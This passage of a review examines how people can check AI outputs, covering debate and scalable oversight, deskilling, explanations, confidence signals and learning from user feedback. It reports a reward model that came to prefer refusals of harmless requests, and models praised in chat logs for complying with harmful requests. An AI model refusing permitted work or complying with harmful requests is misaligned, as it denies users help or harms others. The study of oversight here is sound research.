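People can also lack the knowledge to check something written in their own language, such as a mathematical proof or a long program. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

A model can write a critique that lists possible faults in an answer, so that the person only has to check those. Confirming that line 12 of a proof divides by zero takes much less skill than finding the mistake. But if the person cannot judge the criticism either, they have to take it on trust, as with the explanations of the Spanish translations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. A better critic may therefore be no more useful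 if the work it reviews has also improved.

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Supporters hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. The honest debater can point to the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge has to settle only that step.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early evidence as mixed. In the first experiments, short debates did not help judges. In later ones, the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate worked better than *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer it has been assigned. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. By 2024, debate had therefore helped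 judges who lacked access to the source more than those who lacked knowledge.

Carro and colleagues tested the harder case in 2026. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair in three short rounds. People without expertise in the subject chose the statement they believed, read one debate, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of these people to start with the wrong general belief about the topic.

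| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate were statistically significant, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only confused the judges into guessing. The consultancy group started just above 50%, so guessing could not have improved its accuracy. The weighted vote is more encouraging because it ended well above chance.

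Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helped judges answer a related question that the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the judges had learned something general.

Two other recent experiments used human judges. In one, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 claims judged 70.1% of the claims correctly. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs did better, at 78.5%. One reason to keep human judges even when a model is more accurate is that somebody has to notice when the models go wrong, and they may go wrong together.

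*Confirmation bias* (2025) compared its aids with a more demanding alternative, letting people freely consult a strong model that was usually right. The aids gave no overall advantage. According to the paper, no published test was known in which human judges did better with any such method than by freely consulting a leading model. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not settle this point, because their consultant had to argue for an assigned answer, whether true or false.

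Which comparison is fairer depends on what the reviewer is worried about. If a model is honest and usually right, it is hard to do better than asking it directly, and a debate adds a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Debate is more useful if the model might argue for something false, because the reviewer then hears from an opponent with a reason to expose the error.

### How people gain or lose the ability to check

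Whether users can check an output also depends on what they have learned, and using AI can affect how much they learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment published by Anthropic, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. All of them used Python regularly but had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library works, what a piece of code does, and what is wrong with faulty code.

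The group with AI scored significantly lower on the quiz. Anthropic gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without it, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is only about 15 percentage points. Participants with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap was in finding errors, the skill a programmer needs to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI got better at this because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

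The effect seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
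| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better programmers, so the table does not prove that asking questions protects learning.

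Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, and it measured less than an hour's learning. It cannot show whether the gap would last, or whether programmers who scored lower would miss more errors in AI-written code at work. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so experienced programmers may also learn less about a new tool when AI writes the code.

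Experiments outside programming suggest that AI's effect on people's skills depends on whether the person or the AI does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised maths practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skill improved substantially. These participants went first and the AI corrected them, as in Lin and colleagues' translation study.

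People can also lose a skill they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study looked at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after, when the doctors were using it in some other examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

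This was an observational study, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou points out that the patients differed and that those examined without AI after its introduction may not have been chosen at random. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills in this way and suggested seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

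The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall harder to dismiss. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age and other factors. However, the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

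A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

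| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI significantly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

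The results for the experienced doctors are more informative. After they stopped using AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before they started, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 falls outside that range, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth and used different AI systems. Pedersen and colleagues suggest both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may fade once doctors go back to searching without help.

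## Explanations, confidence signals and forced thinking as aids to judgement

Designers can rarely teach users a new skill, but they can show an explanation, a confidence figure or links to sources alongside a suggestion, or make users think before the answer appears. Any of these aids can change how many suggestions people accept without making them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

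The invented user accepts 76 of 80 right suggestions and 14 of 20 wrong ones, and is right 70% of the time when working alone.

| What the aid does | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 76 | 14 | 83 |
| Makes every suggestion more persuasive | 79 | 18 | 81 |
| Makes every suggestion look doubtful | 60 | 8 | 82 |
| Helps the user recognise wrong suggestions | 76 | 5 | about 89 |

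The aid that makes everything look doubtful cuts overreliance from 70% to 40%, but it leaves the user slightly worse off because it also raises underreliance from 5% to 25%. Reporting only the fall in overreliance would make this aid look successful.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation gives reasons for a suggestion, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced how a program classified a review. Designers hope that people who see a bad reason will notice that the suggestion is wrong.

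Many early experiments seemed to show that this worked, but the AI in them was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often would have raised accuracy, and using the AI's answers alone would have raised it further.

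Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure, and some also saw an explanation.

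On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

That average combines two opposite effects. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. People were more likely to accept advice that came with reasons, whether or not the advice was right. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

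Explanations may have had little to add because participants could already see the AI's confidence figure. For each kind of review, Bansal and colleagues split the AI's 50 recommendations at the median confidence. The upper half contained 24 right answers and one wrong one, and the lower half 18 right and seven wrong. Someone who accepted the upper half without reading the reviews and judged the lower half unaided, with 82% accuracy, would get 44.5 of the 50 beer reviews right (24 + 0.82 × 25). That is also 89%, although people may do worse than usual on reviews where the AI's confidence is low. The experiment doesn't show how much the figure itself helped, because every group that saw recommendations also saw the figure.

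The researchers also tried an adaptive design that showed arguments for the AI's answer when confidence was high and added arguments for the alternative when it was low. People agreed less with the low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. People who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer themselves.

### Explanations that let people check

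Two members of that team later proposed a reason for such results, arguing that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer (Fok and Weld, 2023, *In Search of Verifiability*).

Suppose a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer by reading that one sentence. But if a program calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the next paragraph may call the film terrible.

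The best cases resemble mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments were also easier to check than to find.

The information people need to check an answer depends on the exact question. If a program has to pick the closest of three exits, drawing the path to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help.

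Fok and Weld also compared 29 tasks from published experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the recommendation and confidence figure were enough without an explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. One of the five, a quiz game, also appears in Bansal and colleagues' list of studies where the AI would have done better alone.

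Their account implies that an explanation doesn't have to describe how the program reached its answer. A passage the program found after answering can still prove the answer right. An accurate list of thousands of numerical weights may be no use to a person with one decision to make.

Some answers cannot be verified, even with an explanation. Two loan applicants may have identical files, yet one may repay while the other defaults, so no explanation of the files can show which prediction is right. A right answer can also come with a faulty explanation, and a careful reader may then reasonably but wrongly reject the answer.

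### Measuring error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a score called *error verifiability*. It measures how well a language model's *justification*, the text it writes to support an answer, enables a reader to judge whether that answer is correct.

To calculate the score, a rater first sees only the question and the answer, and says whether the answer is right. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. A rater then judges each answer with the justification, and the score is the average share of correct judgements across the four groups:

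*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

An invented set of results shows how this works.

| Correct judgements with the justification | Rater was correct without it | Rater was mistaken without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 95% | 70% |
| Answer is wrong | 80% | 55% |

The score here is 0.75. Each group has equal weight so that blind acceptance doesn't earn a high score. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything judges 90% of the answers correctly, but scores only 0.5 because they misjudge every answer in both groups of wrong answers.

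Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to a set of 40 competition-level maths questions. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They were correct 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is only about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

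The researchers used the same test to check whether language models could replace human raters. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the best-matched settings scored about 0.5 for agreement with the students. The paper calls this high, though most researchers would call it moderate. All the paper's later experiments use language models as raters.

In those experiments, more accurate models tended to score lower on verifiability. Training on people's preferences between answers also seemed to make mistakes harder to catch. For one small model on school maths problems, raters with the justification caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without it, compared with 60.2% after the model's preference training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Alternatively, a better model's remaining mistakes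 may be on harder questions, where any justification would be difficult to judge.

They then had a model rewrite the justifications without changing the answers.

| How the model rewrote the justification | Change in score, maths | Change in score, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps, more formal wording or simpler wording | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Compared it with other attempts at the question and pointed out disagreements | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
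| Marked false claims that a stronger model had found | Not tried | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changing the style had no consistent benefit, and it made results worse on the school maths problems for all three models tested. The rewrites that reliably helped added new information. Several attempts at a calculation can expose an error when they disagree, but several attempts to recall a fact may repeat the same false answer, so factual questions needed an outside check.

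The gains are modest, and nobody has yet shown that people benefit from them. The outside check also uses a stronger model to examine every claim, and a user with access to that model might do better to ask it in the first place.

### Showing how likely an answer is to be right

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but a chat window usually shows only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information this hides. People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared those estimates with the model's probabilities, which the readers did not see.

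One of the study's measures, *calibration error*, compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. If readers are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. Readers had much larger calibration errors than the models did, and on multiple-choice questions this was mostly because the readers were too confident.

The other measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

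| | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. The models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which they were unsure. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Readers used to better performance would naturally overestimate that share, but this doesn't explain why they were so poor at ranking the answers.

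A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. Readers were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording also strongly affected confidence, which fell when an answer began "I am not sure" and rose when it began "I am sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's probability by keeping only the trials in which the two already matched, such as those where a low-probability answer came with doubtful wording. In these trials, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is one of the clearest cases of an aid improving discrimination instead of just raising or lowering acceptance, though the researchers selected the trials after the experiment and did not test the matched wording live.

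Even so, readers who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves did not get more of them right. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When people overruled the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can solve the problem, look up the answer or pass the question to an expert.

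Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain barely changed the answers' verifiability score. Their result may differ from that of Steyvers and colleagues because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence and asked people for probabilities, whereas Zhu and colleagues had models give yes-or-no ratings. Confidence signals also help only if the model has low confidence when it is wrong. If it is confident in a wrong answer, wording that accurately reflects its confidence will mislead readers more.

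### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets the reader check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared links with explanations in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither.

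One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The correct explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 440 million, which puts Brazil's share at 48%. A reader can check the division but has to take the two populations on trust. If the explanation includes links, the reader can check the populations too.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' study. Links increased acceptance of right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced acceptance of wrong ones, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants could not search the web themselves, so the links were their only means of checking, and they may have clicked more than they would at home. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely opened links.

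Wrong answers also fooled fewer people when the explanation contradicted itself. An explanation might say that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each has hosted twice. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the effect could partly reflect those particular questions. Software could look for contradictions and point them out.

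Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The participants ended up agreeing with 33 of its 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. They then tried follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that Anthropic's advice to keep questioning an answer may sometimes make people more confident without making them more accurate.

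Checking sources worked better in these sessions. In 11 cases, people reached the right answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those they had looked at sources. One person noticed that ChatGPT's answer was based on the wrong size of Go board. But some links did not open and others led to irrelevant pages, which made one participant less confident.

### Highlighted doubts and disclaimers

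Opening a source takes effort, so designers have also tried marking the doubtful parts of a response. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this on a language model's advice, along with a disclaimer about relying on the advice and an "implicit answer", which leaves readers to work out the conclusion themselves.

Four hundred people answered LSAT logic questions and estimated quantities from images. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice in one of these forms.

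The changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, as we would expect if people became more wary of good and bad advice alike. In some conditions, people also grew more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI. As with the highlighted Spanish words, readers still need a way to check whether a marked sentence is true.

### Making people think first

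Some interfaces make it harder to accept an AI suggestion without thinking. They may require users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or make them wait to see it. Researchers call these designs *cognitive forcing functions*. Users who have already reached a conclusion can compare it with the suggestion, and a delay gives them time to reach one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that force people to think significantly reduced overreliance on AI compared with simply showing an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose an interface by customer preference could easily discard the one that prevented the most mistakes.

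People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more from forced thinking than others did, and Shaw and Nave found that such people were already better at resisting wrong advice. Forced thinking may therefore do least for the users who most need it. A person who dislikes the task can type any answer to get past the first screen, or look at their phone until the delay ends.

These designs take up the user's time on every suggestion, including the right ones. Suppose a design adds 20 seconds to each of 100 suggestions, five of which are wrong, and helps the user catch an extra 30% of the wrong ones. The user spends 2,000 seconds to prevent 1.5 errors, or about 22 minutes per error. That is worthwhile if a mistake would send a patient home with the wrong drug, but not if it would misspell a name in an internal memo.

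A designer could save time by interrupting people only when the AI is unsure. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the less confident half of the recommendations contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes, so pausing only on that half would take half as much time and leave out just one mistake. But people would also learn to assume that an answer without a pause is safe, which would make that mistake harder to catch.

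### Asking reviewers for evidence

An organisation can also require people to find their own evidence before they act on a suggestion. Angel Ortmann Lee, a software engineer at Duolingo, gave an example in a 2026 conference talk, *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*. The company's online English exam uses software to detect *copy-typing*, in which a test taker copies out a text instead of composing an answer. Human reviewers watch the recording and decide whether to uphold each alert.

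For a study called *When Machines Mislead*, the company attached false alerts to past sessions without cheating and gave the sessions to experienced reviewers as ordinary work. The reviewers regularly scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks but upheld half of the false alerts. The experiment did not affect anyone's exam result.

The company then changed its written instructions to describe each alert as preliminary and to tell reviewers to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. It did not change the software or the screen.

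| Estimated share of alerts that reviewers upheld | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 50% | 29% |
| Genuine alerts | 91% | 87% |

Under the new instructions, reviewers' acceptance of false alerts fell by 21 percentage points and their acceptance of genuine ones by only four. The instructions therefore produce more correct decisions if over 16% of alerts are false (4 / (4 + 21)). They would be worthwhile at a lower rate of false alerts if a false accusation is worse than a missed case of cheating, as it may well be when someone could lose a university place or a visa.

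Ortmann Lee gives the cheating detector's false-positive rate as 1%. If 100 of 10,000 test takers cheat and the detector catches them all, it will also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so about half of its alerts will be false.

The company compared two studies run one after the other, instead of assigning reviewers to instructions at random, so something other than the instructions may have changed between the studies. The false alerts may also have been unusually easy to dismiss, because they pointed to sessions in which the software had found nothing wrong, whereas a natural false alarm usually comes from typing that does look odd.

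### Evidence without a recommendation

A system can avoid persuading people to accept an answer by not recommending one. Fok and Weld describe an "evaluative" design that presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. For example, a doctor might see which symptoms fit each of three diseases and which do not, without the system saying which disease is likely.

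They describe this design but do not test it. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar one, which highlighted the evidence for both a positive and a negative reading of each review but still showed people the AI's recommendation. In their pilot study, this reduced the harm when the AI was wrong but was less helpful when the AI was right. In the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between two-sided and one-sided explanations, and fewer people found the two-sided ones useful.

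A milder option is to show the evidence before the answer. In *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026), food scientists ask about links between foods, chemicals and diseases. The system finds relevant facts in a database drawn from over 155,000 papers and shows them before the language model's answer. Users can open the sentences behind each fact, correct a faulty search and have the system write a new answer.

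Six people with experience in food science tried the tool. They examined evidence before revealing the answer, and some traced errors back to the search or noticed that the database was incomplete. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether they made better decisions, so it is better evidence of how people might use such a tool than of how well it works.

It also found that users could not detect missing information if they didn't already know it. This limit applies to any display of evidence, because a person who judges only the evidence on the screen still relies on the system to have found the right evidence. In a test of an earlier interface, for example, the system recognised "gout" in a question about spinach and gout but failed to search for spinach, and the only sign was a missing row in a table.

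Withholding the recommendation also deprives the person of information, and this loss is greatest when the program is much more accurate than the person. This approach is more promising when the program's accuracy is uncertain and the person can weigh the evidence well, as readers could with Ki and colleagues' question-and-answer table.

### The aids compared

| Aid | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Cost to the user |
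|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that argues for the answer | Usually rises | Falls | More to read, and often more confidence than the answer deserves |
| Explanation that lets the user verify the answer | Fell when checking was otherwise hard, as in large mazes | Little direct evidence | A short check, where the task allows one |
| Confidence figure | Unclear, because Bansal and colleagues had no group without one | Unclear for the same reason | A glance |
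| Wording that matches the model's confidence | Readers judged answers better in selected trials, but did not answer more questions correctly | Same result | Almost none |
| Links to sources | Fell | Fell, but less than with explanations | Opening and reading the sources |
| Highlighted doubts, disclaimers and implicit answers | Fell | Probably rose, since appropriate reliance generally did not improve | Extra attention, and more work if the answer is only implied |
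| Answering first or waiting | Fell compared with explanations | Little direct evidence | Time on every suggestion, and a less pleasant product |
| Requirement to find independent evidence | Fell from 50% to 29% for false cheating alerts | Rose from 9% to 13% for genuine ones | A search on every alert the reviewer upholds |
| Evidence without a recommendation | No good measurement yet | No good measurement yet | The user makes the whole decision |

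## What a system learns from acceptances and corrections

When someone accepts, rejects or edits a suggestion, the company that runs the system can record the response and use it to improve later suggestions. Collecting this data takes little extra work because people respond to suggestions anyway, but each kind of response gives incomplete information.

| Response | What it reveals | What it conceals |
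|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The person was willing to use the suggestion | Whether they checked it, and whether it was right |
| Rejection | The person did not want this suggestion at this moment | Which part was wrong, and what would have been better |
| Edit | What the person changed, and what they wrote instead | Why they changed it, and any errors they missed |
| Complaint in words | What the person disliked, and sometimes how to fix it | Whether the complaint is fair, and what silent users think |

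An edit is usually a user's most informative response because it shows both what was wrong and how to fix it. Suppose an assistant drafts an email that begins "Dear Professor Okafor" and proposes a meeting on Tuesday. The user changes the greeting to "Hi Ada" and the day to Thursday. Rejecting the draft would have revealed neither problem. But the edit doesn't show which change should carry over to the next email. The new day applied only to that meeting, while the informal greeting might suit every colleague or only Ada.

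An acceptance is the least informative response to a suggestion, since it may mean only that nobody checked it. Code editors can use acceptances to decide when to show a suggestion, but a system that also uses them to decide what to write may learn to repeat mistakes its users missed.

### Learning preferences from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a system that turns past edits into a written description of what the user likes. The system, called CIPHER, does not retrain the language model. It changes only the model's instructions, in six steps:

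1. The user supplies a document to summarise, or notes for an email.
2. CIPHER represents the text as a list of numbers and finds the most similar texts the user supplied before. The experiments used either the closest one or the closest five.
3. It retrieves the description of the user's preferences stored with each of those texts. If there are several, a language model merges them into one.
4. The language model writes a draft, with that description in its instructions.
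5. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER measures the edit cost. This is the Levenshtein distance again, counted in tokens (words or parts of words) instead of characters.
6. If the cost is above a set threshold, a language model compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the changes. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. In both cases it stores the description with the new text.

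After 124 documents in one run, the system's description of how the user wanted encyclopedia articles written was "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting". The user can read and correct such a description, which is much harder to do with a preference stored in a model's weights.

The search for similar texts matters because people want different things from different documents. In the experiments, the user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles, questions and answers for film reviews, and playful stories for news that children would read. CIPHER was not directly given the type of each document.

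This user was another language model, GPT-4, which edited each draft to fit a hidden preference. The table shows the average amount of editing per draft over 200 drafts, for the best version of each method on each task.

| Tokens changed per draft | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One general description based on all past edits | 290 | 134 |
| Similar past edits shown to the model as examples | 193 | 155 |
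| CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| Model told the true preference | 33 | 9 |

Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single general description of the preferred style made the summaries worse than using no learning, presumably because a style that suits a news story for children doesn't suit an encyclopedia article.

CIPHER saved a lot of editing without identifying the preferences very well. In the version that did best on emails, the description it inferred matched the correct preference more closely than the other three only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the email preferences overlap, so a description of the wrong one may still have helped.

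The researchers ran only small checks with people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the method that used past edits as examples. Three other people edited drafts to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with about 77% of drafts written with knowledge of that preference. Nobody used the system for their own work, where preferences may be vaguer and change over time.

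### Complaints and praise in real conversations

Chat users seldom edit an answer inside the chat, but their next message may show what they thought of it. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 such messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Satisfied users usually move on to their next request or leave.

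Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback in the same collection. They labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. The sample was tiny, and they used a broader definition that counted a rephrased request, or a request for missing information, as negative feedback, even though the user may have just had another question. The amount of feedback researchers find in a log therefore depends heavily on how they define it. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. With the best instructions they tried, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had labelled by hand.

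Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS, a collection of conversations with people who mainly wanted to test and compare models. Many of the requests that led to praise there were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and users were praising it for complying. A system that learned to repeat every praised answer would also learn to comply with such requests.

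The researchers then tested several ways of using feedback to train Vicuna-7B, a small language model. In most, a stronger model wrote new answers to old requests, and Vicuna learned to imitate those answers. The scores below are for training on WildChat, and higher is better on both tests.

| Training | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Longer, harder requests (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
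| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, with the complaint taken into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Taking the complaint into account gave the best result on short questions and the worst on longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer questions already stated what the user wanted, and that a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. On the longer questions, training the model to imitate a stronger model's answers to random requests worked better than any use of the feedback.

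Peng and colleagues got more out of conversations by filtering them heavily. They trained a *reward model*, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. They sorted users' responses into five levels and discarded most of the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 examples on four levels, from outright rejection (1) to clear satisfaction (4). The reward model estimates the probability that an answer belongs above each of the first three levels, and its score is:

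*R* = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6.

Users often object when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, so good answers get recorded as bad ones. The researchers corrected 572 such cases out of 186,000 responses, about 0.3% of the data. In a test of the smaller of their two reward models, this raised the share of harmful requests for which it preferred the refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But the share of harmless requests for which it preferred the helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The correction was a net improvement, but it also made the reward model favour refusals where they were not wanted. A few hundred mislabelled responses can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal.

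### How accepted errors get into the training data

Peng and colleagues could correct unfair complaints because the log showed both the request and the refusal. An error the user missed is harder to correct because the log looks the same as it would for a right answer.

The invented user described at the start accepts 76 right suggestions and 14 wrong ones. A company that counts every acceptance as a success will record 90 successes, and nearly one in six will be an error. CIPHER has the same weakness. If a hurried user sends an email in the wrong style without editing it, CIPHER stores the style description used for that email as if the user had confirmed it, and may retrieve that description for the next similar email. The CIPHER experiments did not test for this problem because GPT-4 played a user who read every draft.

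Training a system on records of what users accept and correct removes the errors people notice but does little about the rest. Suppose users accept 95% of right answers, 10% of wrong answers with an obvious flaw, and 90% of wrong answers with a hidden flaw. Replacing an obviously wrong answer with a right one raises its acceptance rate by 85 percentage points, but hiding the flaw raises it by 80. Correcting an answer whose flaw is already hidden raises it by only 5.

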